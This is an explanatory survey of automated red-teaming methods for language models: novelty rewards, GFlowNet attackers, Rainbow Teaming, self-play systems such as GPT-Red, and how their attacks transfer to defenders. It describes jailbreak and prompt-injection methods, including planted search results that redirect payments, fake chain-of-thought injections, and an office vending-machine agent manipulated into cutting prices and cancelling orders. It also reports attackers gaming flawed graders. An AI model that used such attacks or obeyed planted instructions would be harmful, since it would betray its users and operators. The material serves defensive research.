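A novelty reward also encourages nonsense, since a string of random words is unlike any earlier attack. Nonsense can also mistakenly get a high toxicity score from the classifier, according to a news account from MIT's computer science and AI laboratory. In their chatbot tests, Hong and colleagues therefore subtracted a further penalty, another classifier's estimate of the probability that an attack was gibberish.

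### What the experiments found

The attacker in every test was the 137-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a model from 2019. In the first task, it received the first four words of a film review and added up to ten tokens, which are words or parts of words. The target, another copy of GPT-2, then continued the text. An attack succeeded if a hate-speech classifier rated the continuation as toxic. In the second task, the attacker read three ordinary instructions and wrote a fourth of up to twenty tokens, which went to the target. The targets were Dolly, a 7-billion-parameter model from the software company Databricks, and a version of GPT-2, both trained to follow instructions. The researchers generated about 100,000 attacks in the first task and 40,000 in the second, and ran each method three times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices.

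They compared their method with plain reinforcement learning, prompting, few-shot prompting, and a method published by Stephen Casper and others in 2023, which rewards the attacker for variety in the target's responses.

On the film reviews, the novelty reward produced about as many toxic continuations as the other kinds of reinforcement learning, but from much more varied attacks. On the instructions, it produced both more toxic responses and more varied attacks. Hong and colleagues suggest that exploring helped more in the second task because successful attacks were harder to find. When they repeated the comparison on an image generator, the novelty reward again made the attacks more varied without making them less successful.

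Each method had 120,000 attempts on two stronger targets, Vicuna-7B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. The novelty reward produced about 50,000 different prompts that drew a response with a toxicity score above 0.9, while the other methods produced around 500. Success rate alone would have been a misleading way to compare the methods. On Vicuna, the method that rewards varied responses had a higher attack success rate than the novelty reward, but most of its prompts were identical, word for word.

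Plain reinforcement learning was very unreliable. In four runs against GPT-3.5 that differed only in the random seed, it found 11, 39, 69 and 8,395 different prompts that scored above 0.9. Two of the runs found something that worked and repeated it, while the other two kept varying their prompts but found almost nothing that worked. Because the seed alone can change the result by a factor of more than 700, three runs per method are too few to make small differences between the averages reliable. Even the best of these runs still fell far short of 50,000.

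Hong and colleagues then asked whether something simpler would do the job. They used the film-review task for this.

- *A different KL weight.* A larger β made the attacks more varied and less successful. No value of β matched the novelty reward on both.
- *A higher temperature.* The sampling temperature controls how often a model picks unlikely words. Raising it from 0.7 to 2.0 added some variety, but far less than the novelty reward did.
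- *The entropy bonus alone.* It slightly improved success and the variety of meanings, and had no effect on word overlap.
- *The novelty terms.* Rewarding low word overlap improved both measures of variety, including the one for meaning. All three terms together gave the most variety, with about the same success rate as the other combinations.

Hong and colleagues think the first three remedies fall short because they take no account of what the attacker has already written. Another of their results supports this explanation. Dolly's responses were less varied under the method that directly rewards varied responses than under the novelty reward, which is based only on the attacks. The researchers think this is because the older method compares responses only within the current batch, so the attacker can elicit the same ones again in the next batch.

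These comparisons favour the new method a little. Training rewarded the attacker for lowering Self-BLEU and embedding similarity, so it was likely to do well on those two measures in the results. This objection applies less to the count of 50,000 different prompts, but that count includes prompts that differ by only one word.

Among the values Hong and colleagues tried, a weight of 1.0 worked best for the two novelty terms, while raising the weight of the entropy bonus to 1.0 clearly reduced the success rate. They then used the same settings for every experiment, but they list tuning as the method's main limitation because the right weights may depend on the model and the task. They suggest an algorithm that would prioritize harm and reward novelty only afterwards.

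*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) supports them with results from a much more capable attacker, Qwen3-8B. Reinforcement learning made the attacker succeed more often, but its successful attacks were slightly less varied, on average, than those of the same model without the training. In some runs, an extra reward for diversity raised both variety and success on goals absent from training. It also made training less stable, and some runs collapsed and produced very poor attackers.

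### What the Llama 2 result shows

Hong and colleagues also tried their attacker on the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2-Chat, which had been trained with RLHF. Meta had reported that this model gave no toxic responses to a standard set of prompts, but the attacker found 196 prompts whose responses a classifier rated as toxic. The result looks impressive because the attacker was about a fiftieth of the target's size, and both the paper's abstract and MIT CSAIL's account feature it.

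The paper prints 14 different responses, most of them silly but harmless. The classifier's highest score, 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, went to a response saying that cats can't be friends with people because they aren't sentient. Others state that college football is not a real activity, that dogs and cats can't live in the same house, and that Spain is a country and therefore can't have the best men in any industry. When a garbled prompt mentioned dating children, Llama 2 replied that children can't consent, which is what a developer would want it to say, but the classifier scored the reply 0.97. The response closest to an insult claims that a Chinese cook has no personal life or experiences.

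These responses all stem from an instruction the researchers gave Llama 2 to explain itself whenever a question made no sense, which it also applied to sensible questions. Its explanations usually say that someone or something cannot do something. For this test, Hong and colleagues had switched to the classifier that Meta used, which was trained on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements that includes hateful remarks about groups of people without obvious slurs. The classifier may well have learned that sentences about what a group cannot do are probably hateful. If so, the attacker had found a reliable way to make Llama 2 produce sentences that the classifier wrongly flagged as hateful.

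Bai and colleagues' target model had apparently exploited quirks of its preference model in much the same way. The novelty reward could worsen this problem because it pushes the attacker toward unusual text, of which the classifier has seen few examples.

We can't tell how many of the 196 are mistakes, because the other 182 responses aren't in the paper. The researchers may have left out the most offensive ones, but people seldom illustrate a result with its weakest examples, so the true number of toxic responses is probably well below 196. The attacker did find that Llama 2 would reject ordinary questions with confident falsehoods, which is a real fault that a developer would want to know about, though it isn't toxicity.

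The researchers knew that an attacker can overfit to its classifier, and they report some checks in an appendix. On Dolly's responses, the scores of the hate-speech classifier from the main experiments correlated at 0.95 and 0.92 with those of two other classifiers. Classifiers can share mistakes, however, so Hong and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to judge 3,000 responses for each method. It agreed with the classifier about 76% of the time. According to the labels on the results table, GPT-4 agreed on only 53% of the responses that the classifier had called toxic. The summary scores beside the table don't match those labels, but they would if the two axes were swapped, in which case the figure would be 87%. Either way, the check used a different classifier and target model from those used for Llama 2, so it gives little reassurance about the Llama 2 results.

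### The comparison with people

To test how well people could elicit toxic responses from Llama 2, the researchers recruited 16 participants from among themselves and their colleagues. Each had five minutes, and together they made 100 attempts. No attempt drew a response with a toxicity score above 0.5. Hong and colleagues call this result surprising and conclude that it "underscores the strength of automatic red teaming".

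People may have been better than the attacker model or much worse, but the pilot study was too small to show which. If the model wrote about 40,000 prompts, as in the other tests with instructions, its 196 successes amount to a success rate of 0.5%. At that rate, a person making 100 attempts would average half a success and have a 61% chance of getting none.

The contest was also uneven because the participants had only 80 minutes in total, or 48 seconds per attempt, while the attacker model had tens of thousands of attempts and learned from the score of each one. Nothing suggests that any of the participants was an experienced red-teamer. The two sides were probably looking for different things too. A person who wants a toxic response will ask for something toxic, which Llama 2 had learned to refuse. The classifier's highest scores came from questions about cats and parents, which nobody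 trying to provoke hate speech would think to ask. If most of the attacker model's successes were classifier errors, the contest mainly showed that people were worse at finding those errors.

This pilot takes up only a few lines of an appendix, so it would be unfair to judge the paper by it. The paper's main argument is about earlier attack models trained by reinforcement learning. Hong and colleagues say human red teaming is expensive and slow, but they criticize only these earlier models for low coverage, and their experiments address that problem directly.

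MIT CSAIL's account goes further, describing human red teaming as "often ineffective at generating a wide enough variety of prompts" and reporting that the new technique outperformed human testers by producing more distinct prompts. The templates used by Anthropic's crowdworkers suggest that the first claim may be true, but the paper does not measure how varied human attacks are, and its only human testers were the 16 in the pilot. In the figures from Perez and colleagues, crowdworkers' questions were somewhat less varied by Self-BLEU than those from a plain prompt, but more varied than those from any version of reinforcement learning.

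### New wording and new types of attack

The novelty reward solves the problem Hong and colleagues set out to fix, which was an attacker that keeps writing the same sentence. But both novelty terms compare texts, and a red team needs new types of attack. Two texts can use different words and even cover different subjects while relying on the same trick.

In the paper's sample of attacks on Dolly, plain reinforcement learning had mostly settled on one question comparing two groups of people. The nine examples from the novelty reward are all worded differently, but at least five concern sex. Several are unfinished sentences, which exploit Dolly's tendency to continue a text when it should have followed an instruction. These attacks are highly diverse by the metrics, but a person sorting them into types might need only two or three headings. The MIT researchers seem to have seen this as a limitation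 too, because MIT CSAIL reports that they wanted the attacker to cover a wider variety of topics in future.

More recent attackers have the same problem. *PIPETTE* (2026) reports that an attacker can satisfy a diversity reward by rewording a few strategies.

The novelty reward encourages an attacker model to explore only what it is able to write within the format the researchers allow, so some types of attack were out of reach. Each attack was a single message, so the attacker couldn't lead a conversation gradually towards a forbidden subject. In the main tests on chatbots, the message had at most twenty tokens, which is too few to fill a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour. GPT-2, the attacker model, could hardly have translated a request into a rare language or encoded it either.

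## Other methods for generating varied attacks

A novelty reward changes how the attacker is scored, but the attacker still learns to maximize its score. Other researchers have changed that objective or taken the choice of attack type away from the attacker. They tested most of these methods on small or pre-2025 models, so the success rates are more useful for comparing methods than for judging today's chatbots.

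### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, trained an attacker to write each attack with a probability proportional to its reward. If the reward is a harm score and the attacker knows two attacks, A scoring 0.9 and B scoring 0.8, it should write A 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8) = 53% of the time and B 47% of the time. An attacker trained only to maximise the average score would end up writing only A.

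A model trained in this way is called a generative flow network, or GFlowNet. For each attack x, training minimises the error

(log Z + log p(x) − log R(x))²

where p(x) is the probability that the attacker writes x, R(x) is the reward for x, and Z is the total reward of all possible attacks. If the attacker writes A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, the error is 0.28 for A and 2.40 for B, so training mostly pushes B up. At 53% and 47%, both errors are zero.

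Lee and colleagues compute the reward as

R = toxicity^(1/β) × reference probability^(1/γ)

The toxicity is a classifier's score for the target model's replies. The reference probability is how likely the attacker was to write the text before training, and it favours attacks that read like ordinary language. The numbers β and γ set how sharply the reward distinguishes between attacks. If A and B have the same reference probability and β is 1, the attacker should write them 53% and 47% of the time. If β is 0.1, it should write them 76% and 24% of the time. If β is 0.01, it should write A about 130,000 times as often as B, which is mode collapse again.

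This is close to the formula for the ideal attacker under reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The two formulas are identical if γ is 1 and the harm score is the logarithm of the toxicity. The two methods may therefore have much the same ideal attacker, but GFlowNet training reaches it differently. About half of its training attacks come from a store of earlier ones, so the attacker keeps learning from attacks it no longer writes.

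Lee and colleagues struggled to find a β that gave both variety and success, so they added a second stage. They collected every first-stage attack that passed thresholds for toxicity and naturalness. Then they went back to the original attacker and trained it to imitate the collection, weighting every attack equally. The second stage took about two hours, compared with almost 42 for the first, and raised the share of attacks that worked against Gemma 2B, a small Google model, from 12% to 85%.

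Attacks written for Gemma also worked between 23% and 77% of the time on ten other models. Plain reinforcement learning converged on nearly a single prompt, which worked 98% of the time on Gemma and 91% on one other model, but never on the remaining nine.

In this comparison, Lee and colleagues' version of the novelty reward found no attack on Gemma or Llama 2-Chat that scored above 0.2 for toxicity. Hong and colleagues had reported 196 successful attacks on the same Llama model, but with a different classifier. The new result makes it more likely that many of the 196 were classifier errors, although researchers rarely tune a competing method as carefully as their own.

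*DiveR-CT* (2024), which proposes another reinforcement-learning method, argues that proportional sampling gives the attacker no incentive to explore new kinds of attack. The attacker can sample an attack in the right proportion only after generating it at least once. The store of earlier attacks keeps what the attacker has already found, but it still finds new attacks only through chance variation in what it writes.

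### What Stable-GFlowNet repairs

Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, found that GFlowNet attackers still suffered from mode collapse. Their version makes three changes to the training.

The original method has to estimate Z, the total reward of all possible attacks, which nobody can calculate for real text. If the estimate is too low, every attack seems rarer than it should be, so training raises the probability of whichever one the attacker has just written. Over many samples these pushes would largely cancel out, but in small batches they add noise that can start a collapse. Kwon and colleagues compare attacks in pairs instead and minimise

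(log(p(A) / p(B)) − log(R(A) / R(B)))²

Z has the same effect on both attacks, so it cancels out. In the example, the error is 4.32 when the attacker writes A 90% of the time and zero at 53%, so the goal hasn't changed.

The rewards are also noisy because the target model may answer the same attack differently each time. Kwon and colleagues therefore ignore pairs whose rewards are too similar. In their main setting, one reward has to be at least about 1.65 times the other, so training would skip the comparison between A and B. Training can still balance A and B indirectly by comparing each with a much weaker attack.

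The last problem is gibberish. The toxicity classifier often gave it scores of 0.2 or 0.3, and an attacker can get stuck producing it for these easy rewards. Lee and colleagues discouraged gibberish by multiplying the reward by the reference probability, but this also keeps the attacker close to what it would have written anyway. The new method averages the log probabilities of only the seven least likely tokens in an attack and removes the reward if the average is too low, so an attack can contain a rare name or two without losing its reward.

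Kwon and colleagues tested 1,024 attacks from each method on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, and grouped the successful ones by meaning. With the original GFlowNet, 94% of attacks succeeded, but they fell into only 18 groups. With the new version, 93% succeeded and fell into 134 groups. With plain reinforcement learning, 92% succeeded and fell into three groups.

The gibberish filter seems to have helped most. In separate tests, replacing the reference probability with the filter raised the original method's count from 14 groups to 67. Comparing pairs then raised it to 108, and ignoring similar rewards raised it to 121. Comparing each attack with its batch's average worked about as well as comparing pairs, at 106 groups, so the benefit came from removing Z, not from using pairs.

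The 134 groups are based on similarity of meaning, not the trick used, so they are not 134 types of attack. The attacks covered seven categories of harm, compared with four for the original, but were concentrated on violent crime. About half also worked on gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI that is larger than the one they were written for.

### Filling a grid of risks and styles

A developer can also decide in advance how the attacks should vary. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) starts with a grid that crosses ten kinds of risk, such as criminal planning and self-harm, with ten attack styles, such as role-play and misspelling. Each of the 100 cells holds the best attack found so far for that combination.

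Language models write the first attacks and then improve them. In each round, the program picks an existing attack at random, then picks a different cell to fill, favouring cells whose attacks work badly. One model rewrites the attack to suit the new cell's risk and then its style. The program discards the rewrite if its wording is too close to the original. Otherwise, the target model responds to it, and a judge model compares this response with the one produced by the attack already in the cell. The program keeps the attack that drew the more harmful response.

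Picking the cell first prevents the rewriting model from neglecting whole categories. The judge compares responses instead of scoring them because scores have a maximum, and once an attack reaches it, a better attack can't score higher.

After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 judged that about 92% of the attacks in the grid worked on the smallest Llama 2-Chat and Llama 3 models, and 98% worked on Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Two simpler versions did worse, one that wrote each attack from scratch and one that improved each cell's attack without borrowing from other cells. An attack that works for one kind of harm is apparently a good starting point for another.

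Because each cell holds one attack, the success rate here also measures coverage of the grid. At 92%, about 92 of the 100 combinations have a working attack, and the developer can see which ones don't. But the grid includes only combinations of items on its two lists. If a team left encoded requests off the list of styles, it could fill every cell without testing any encoded requests.

### Choosing the goals first

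In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) have a language model write thousands of specific goals instead of using a fixed grid. For some experiments, they gave a model a few examples and asked it for varied goals. For others, a model read Anthropic's red-team data and described what each attack was meant to elicit.

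For each goal, the model also writes a criterion that becomes a yes-or-no question for a judge model, and the judge's probability of "yes" is the reward. For example, if the goal is to make a chatbot urge the user to exercise, the question is whether the response does so. Having a criterion for each goal is particularly useful for prompt injection, where no general classifier would work because the same response can be right for one user and wrong for another.

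The attacker receives a goal and a simple sample attack, which usually fails, and learns to write one that works. Its reward is the product of several scores, so a high score on one can't make up for a very low score on another. The scores reward success, similarity to the sample, and brevity. Similarity to the sample keeps attacks on different goals distinct, and brevity is rewarded because padding is an easy way to make attacks look different.

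Even so, the attacker often reused a format, such as a request for a satirical article, with different goals. Beutel and colleagues therefore had it make several attempts at each goal and rewarded each attempt for differing from the most similar earlier one. In the full method, they also stripped the embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) of the directions that distinguish one goal from another. The remaining directions should mostly reflect style, so the attacker gains little reward by changing the subject.

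They tested the method on GPT-4 Turbo, with these results for jailbreaks. Higher numbers in the last two columns mean more variety.

| Method | Attack success rate (share of attacks) | Variety overall | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with a sample attack | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Novelty reward | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Separate goals and rewards | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
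| The same, with several attempts per goal | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, comparing only style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The full method succeeded somewhat less often but produced attacks with much more varied styles. It also did better than the novelty reward on every measure, although the novelty reward's success rate varied enormously across its three runs. Beutel and colleagues read the attacks and thought those from the novelty reward looked fairly uniform, despite their measured variety.

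But the attacks mostly missed their assigned goals. The table counts an attack as a success if OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged the response, whatever the response was about. When the researchers instead counted only responses that met the assigned goal, the success rate was 15% for the method with separate goals and 3% for the versions with several attempts. The success part of the reward averaged the classifier's score and the judge's answer, so an attack could earn half of that part with any unsafe response. The varied goals therefore contributed less than the design suggests, and further tests showed that staying close to the varied sample attacks increased diversity more.

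This problem didn't arise with prompt injection, where the judge's answer was the only measure of success. The sample attacks alone worked 2% of the time on goals kept out of training, compared with 32% to 42% for the trained attackers.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, published by NVIDIA researchers in April 2026, extends this idea. A person describes a goal, such as producing malicious software. A large model then writes specific examples of the goal, ways to disguise the request, and five yes-or-no questions for a judge. The attacker, Qwen3-8B, combines an example with a disguise and receives a reward if the attack works.

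Training raised the attacker's average success rate from 34% to 85% on the kinds of goal it was trained on, but only from 21% to 29% on unfamiliar ones. Another version reached 38% on unfamiliar goals. Success on some of these goals peaked early and then fell, probably because the attacker was overfitting to its training goals.

Training didn't make the successful attacks more varied. Adding a diversity reward helped on unfamiliar goals in one setting but made training collapse in another. This reward compares each new attack with a fixed set written by the untrained model, so an attacker could in principle earn it by repeating one unusual attack. Hong and colleagues instead compare each new attack with everything the attacker has written so far. The collapse happened with the settings that had otherwise worked best, and the resulting attacker rarely succeeded even on familiar goals. The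 researchers gave success and diversity equal weight and lacked the resources to test other weights, so better tuning might prevent the collapse.

### Recombining tactics that people invented

People have already posted many useful tactics online. An earlier system, WildTeaming, collected about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 tactics from the internet, picked some at random, and told an attacker model to combine them. There are more than 8 trillion ways to combine one request with two tactics, so most random choices fail against a well-protected target.

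Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, replace the random choice with one based on the results of earlier attacks. For each attack, their program draws 500 random combinations, and a very small neural network predicts how well each will work and how uncertain that prediction is. The program then draws a random score for each combination from a bell curve centred on the prediction and picks the combination with the highest score. The curve is wider when the prediction is less certain, so the program sometimes picks combinations whose results the network cannot yet predict well.

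The attacker model writes an attack from the chosen request and tactics, the target model responds, and a judge decides whether the attack worked. The network learns from the outcome, and the program never reuses a combination that succeeded. Because the network works with embeddings, a success with one tactic also raises the success it predicts for similar tactics.

Across 10,000 attempts on Llama 3 70B, random combination succeeded 9% of the time. The learning version succeeded 16% of the time with a setting that favoured exploration and 45% with one that favoured what had already worked. On Mistral 7B, a weaker target, the corresponding rates were 25%, 36% and 57%. Zymet and colleagues at the bank Capital One report that variety improved too, but one of their measures, the number of different harmful requests among the successes, tends to rise simply because there are more successes.

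The method searches ideas that people have already recorded, so it isn't designed to invent new tactics. Zymet and colleagues see value in searching recorded ideas, because an attacker that works by trial and error may never try attacks that are already public.

### Defending with one method's attacks against another's

Varied attacks are useful for training only if they also protect the target model against attacks it wasn't trained on. Kwon and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning copies of their target model, each to refuse attacks from a different method, and then attacking every copy with every method. The table shows the share of 1,024 attacks that worked in each case. It includes Jailbreak-R1, an attacker with 8 billion parameters that reasons before it writes. The researchers used it as published, without training it on their target.

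| Attacks from | No added training | Trained on GFlowNet | Trained on Jailbreak-R1 | Trained on Rainbow Teaming | Trained on Stable-GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty reward | 36.75% | 0.10% | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.00% |
| GFlowNet | 93.75% | 4.69% | 19.86% | 64.13% | 0.03% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.36% | 2.96% | 0.26% | 4.82% | 0.55% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.11% | 0.33% | 0.46% | 1.76% | 0.23% |
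| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.55% | 22.53% | 56.25% | 83.24% | 0.75% |

Training on Stable-GFlowNet's attacks protected the model most widely. The trained model resisted more than 99% of the attacks from every method, including the original GFlowNet, whereas a model trained on the original's attacks still failed against 23% of Stable-GFlowNet's. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024. A model trained on attacks from their two-stage method resisted the other reinforcement-learning attackers, but models trained on those attackers' output couldn't resist the two-stage method's attacks.

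Training on Rainbow Teaming's data protected the model well against that method's own attacks but poorly against those from both GFlowNets. The comparison may be unfair, though. The 66% success rate for Rainbow Teaming's attacks is doubtful, because an appendix to the same paper lists only 38 successes out of 1,024, or about 4%. The researchers trained on roughly 900 attacks per method and repeated attacks when a method had too few successes. If Rainbow Teaming had only 38, the model saw each about 24 times, and this lack of variety may explain the weak protection.

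Kwon and colleagues also trained every copy on the same two public collections of harmful requests, but didn't report how well that training would have worked alone. It may explain why attacks generated with the novelty reward failed almost completely against every copy. The added training hardly changed the model's score on a test of general knowledge, but they didn't check whether the model became more likely to refuse harmless requests that look dangerous.

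The protection transferred from one attacker to another, but the attackers were similar. All of them wrote single messages, and both GFlowNets started from the same small model, trained on the same harmful requests. The attackers also appear to have trained only against the original target model or, in Jailbreak-R1's case, other models. The 0.75% therefore doesn't show how long the protection would last against an attacker that could train against the defended model.

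## Training attacker and defender together

A defender trained on a fixed set of attacks eventually resists nearly all of them, and after that the set has little left to teach it. The arithmetic of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning method, shows why. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and training compares each response's reward with those of the rest of the group:

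advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a defender responds to one attack sixteen times and gets a reward of 1 for each of twelve safe responses and 0 for each of four harmful ones. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each safe response has an advantage of 0.58 and each harmful one has an advantage of −1.73. If all sixteen responses are safe, every advantage is zero and the defender learns nothing from the attack. A defender that resists an attack 99% of the time will give sixteen safe responses in about 85% of groups, so most of the computing power spent on that attack is wasted.

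A defender that no longer fails on a given set of attacks may still be easy to attack in other ways, because the people attacking it can change their methods. One answer is to let the attacker learn from the improved defender and then train the defender on whatever the attacker finds next. Meta did this with human annotators, who attacked each new version of Llama 2-Chat, but an attacker model can go through many more rounds.

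### Taking turns

*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues at Meta, 2023) used one language model to write attack prompts and another to respond to them, while other models scored the responses for safety and helpfulness. The researchers then trained the attacker on its successful prompts and the defender on its own best responses, and repeated the process. After four rounds, the defender's rate of unsafe responses to adversarial prompts had fallen by up to 84.7%. Later work still alternates between attacker and defender, although the models used in *MART* are long out of date.

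In self-play, the attacker and defender learn during the same training run. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used one model for both roles in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, and counted the attacker's gain as the defender's loss. They reported that this produced more varied attacks than training an attacker against a fixed defender, and a safer defender than training one against a fixed attacker.

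In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) used separate attacker and defender models and trained them alternately with GRPO, freezing one while updating the other. For harmful goals, a judge model scored how fully the defender's response met the attacker's goal, from 0 to 1, and the defender's reward was 1 minus that score. Training also included harmless requests, for which the defender was rewarded for helpfulness, so it couldn't maximize its reward by refusing everything.

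The attacker also stops learning if the defender resists every attack, because all the attacker's rewards are then the same and its advantages are zero. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore trained the attacker alone before letting the defender learn. They also rewarded the attacker for writing prompts that kept to the goal and the assigned strategy, so it could still learn when every attack failed.

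Their attackers worked on models and goals absent from training, and the defenders became safer while keeping their general abilities. But the attacks grew less varied as training went on, and two recent techniques meant to prevent this didn't solve the problem. The researchers think learning from this shrinking range of attacks may have limited the defenders' protection against unfamiliar ones.

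### How GPT-Red trains

By December 2025, OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to find prompt injections against the agent in its web browser (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). GPT-Red, which the company described in July 2026, covers many more kinds of task. Wallace and colleagues started it from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained it alongside a group of defenders.

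Each round begins with a task and a defender chosen to carry it out. The task is usually one that OpenAI already used to train its models' ordinary abilities. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the agenda of a youth football camp, and the defender searches the web for ideas. The training program picks a place where an outsider could plant text, such as a search result, and gives GPT-Red a goal, in this case to get the defender to write an agenda that instructs parents to send their fees to a particular bank account.

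GPT-Red usually receives the user's latest message and the original text that it may alter. It writes an attack and sends it to a tool that inserts it and runs the defender. The tool returns what the defender did, the judge models' scores, and sometimes the probabilities the defender assigned to its words. GPT-Red can then revise the attack and try again, or write a short program that tests many variations at once. In a separate test with an untrained attacker, revising one attack after each result worked more often than making the same number of independent attempts, especially when the attacker could make many queries.

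GPT-Red submits one final attack when it judges the attack good enough or runs out of time. Programs and language models check that the attack is valid, for instance that it has the format of a real search result and isn't too long. An invalid attack gets no reward. Without this check, GPT-Red could learn to win by doing things no outsider could do, such as rewriting the user's standing instructions to the agent.

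The program then inserts the final attack and lets the defender continue with its task. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender does what the attack was designed to make it do. The defender earns a reward if it resists the attack and finishes the original task. The two rewards usually aren't exact opposites, because both models can fail. If the defender ignores the planted text but never produces the agenda, neither earns a reward. If the defender were rewarded for resistance alone, it could learn to stop working whenever a web page looked odd.

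Finally, reinforcement learning updates both models, making the attacker more likely to repeat successful attacks and the defender more likely to repeat responses that withstood attacks. The next round starts with these slightly changed models.

Jailbreaks need a different score because there is usually no action to check. A judge model estimates how close the defender's response comes to the most harmful answer possible. Training pushes GPT-Red to raise this score and the defender to lower it. The program rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for a translation, since the user learns nothing new from the reply. It also rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have.

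Despite these checks, attackers sometimes succeed by exploiting the grader's mistakes rather than by making the defender break its instructions. In one example from the paper, the defender's instructions banned special symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the checking program counted as a violation. Wallace and colleagues report that their attacker models commonly exploit such ambiguous cases. The same problem probably inflated Hong and colleagues' count of toxic responses from Llama 2, and here it would also penalize the defender when it had done nothing wrong.

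### Whether the two sides keep improving

Training an attacker and a defender against each other could lead to a cycle in which both models keep changing but neither improves. The attacker might switch from one type of attack to another, the defender might forget how to resist the first while learning to resist the second, and the attacker could then switch back.

Wallace and colleagues checked whether the models were cycling through the same strategies in smaller experiments on direct prompt injection, in which a user's message tries to override the developer's instructions. The attacker's success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to stop a strategy and recovered when the attacker found another. They also saved copies of both models during training and matched them against each other. Later attackers almost always did better than earlier ones against every copy of the defender. The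 defender's resistance to held-out attacks also rose fairly steadily. These are good signs that the models weren't cycling, at least on this task.

The researchers also compared three ways of producing attacks for the defender to train on. The first attacker was a fixed model that wrote attacks from a prompt, the second was a similar model that could query the defender and revise its attacks, and the third learned through self-play. Defenders trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and became the most robust. This is the most direct evidence in the paper that the attacker should keep learning, but the experiment used a smaller defender than OpenAI's main models and only direct prompt injections.

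Attackers also benefited from training against a defender that changed. Attackers trained against a fixed defender became good at beating it but did worse against others, and were more likely to settle on a few strategies.

### One defender or many

In OpenAI's early experiments, self-play with a single defender often led to mode collapse, even though the defender kept learning. An attacker can use one strategy until the defender learns to stop it, then switch to another. It may therefore try many strategies over the whole run but only a few at any moment.

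Several defenders can change this if they have different weaknesses. Suppose there are three defenders, each vulnerable to a different type of attack that works 90% of the time on it and 10% of the time on the other two. An attacker that always uses the same type succeeds 37% of the time on average. One that identifies the defender and uses the matching type succeeds 90% of the time, so training would reward it for keeping all three types. But if a fourth type worked 95% of the time on every defender, the attacker would do best using only that type and would collapse again. Adding defenders therefore helps only if they differ in what they resist, and Wallace and colleagues recommend defenders that are highly robust to different types of attack.

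The researchers demonstrated the effect by training an early attacker against nine defenders that didn't learn, then trying the attacks it found against each defender on the other eight. Many of these attacks failed against the other defenders, so the attacker had learned to adapt to its opponent. This shows that its attacks differed between defenders, but doesn't measure how much they varied against any one defender. The researchers also didn't publish a measured comparison between using one defender and using many, so the claim that using many reduces mode collapse rests mainly on their account of the early experiments.

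### What GPT-Red found

OpenAI tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on its own copy of scenarios from Gray Swan's 2025 contest on indirect prompt injection. The paper on the contest, by Dziemian and colleagues, lists co-authors from Meta, Anthropic and the British and American government testing bodies as well as OpenAI. The scenarios and goals were different from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red found successful attacks on 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people, according to OpenAI's announcement.

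GPT-Red could query the target and revise its attacks, an advantage the contestants didn't have within a conversation. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack and considerably better when it could use the query tool. Part of GPT-Red's lead therefore came from the tool, but GPT-Red also beat GPT-5.5 when both could make the same number of queries.

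GPT-Red also attacked a real agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order. In ten tasks of stealing data from a coding agent, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks that worked.

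GPT-Red's best-known discovery is the fake chain of thought. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it responds. The attacker plants text that imitates this reasoning, so the defender mistakes the attacker's instructions for its own conclusions. OpenAI's researchers hadn't seen this type of attack before. But a team outside OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that it had come up with a very similar one at around the same time, for a contest OpenAI launched in August 2025. OpenAI says GPT-Red found it first. Either way, people also thought of it, so it doesn't show that GPT-Red can find types of attack that people would miss.

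### What GPT-5.6 learned from it

OpenAI trained GPT-Red in self-play against other models, then used it to write attacks for GPT-5.6's training. It had used earlier versions of the attacker in the same way for several previous models. GPT-5.6 can therefore reach a point where it has nothing more to learn from one version of GPT-Red, which is presumably why OpenAI plans to train a stronger attacker for later models.

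To test for transfer, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one data set from each area, such as web search, and all of agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs programs.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result | How new the test was |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out attacks, data sets and coding tasks | Resisted more than 50% in every group and 89% in the best | Absent from training |
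| GPT-Red attacking in the contest's scenarios | Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded | New scenarios, familiar attacker |
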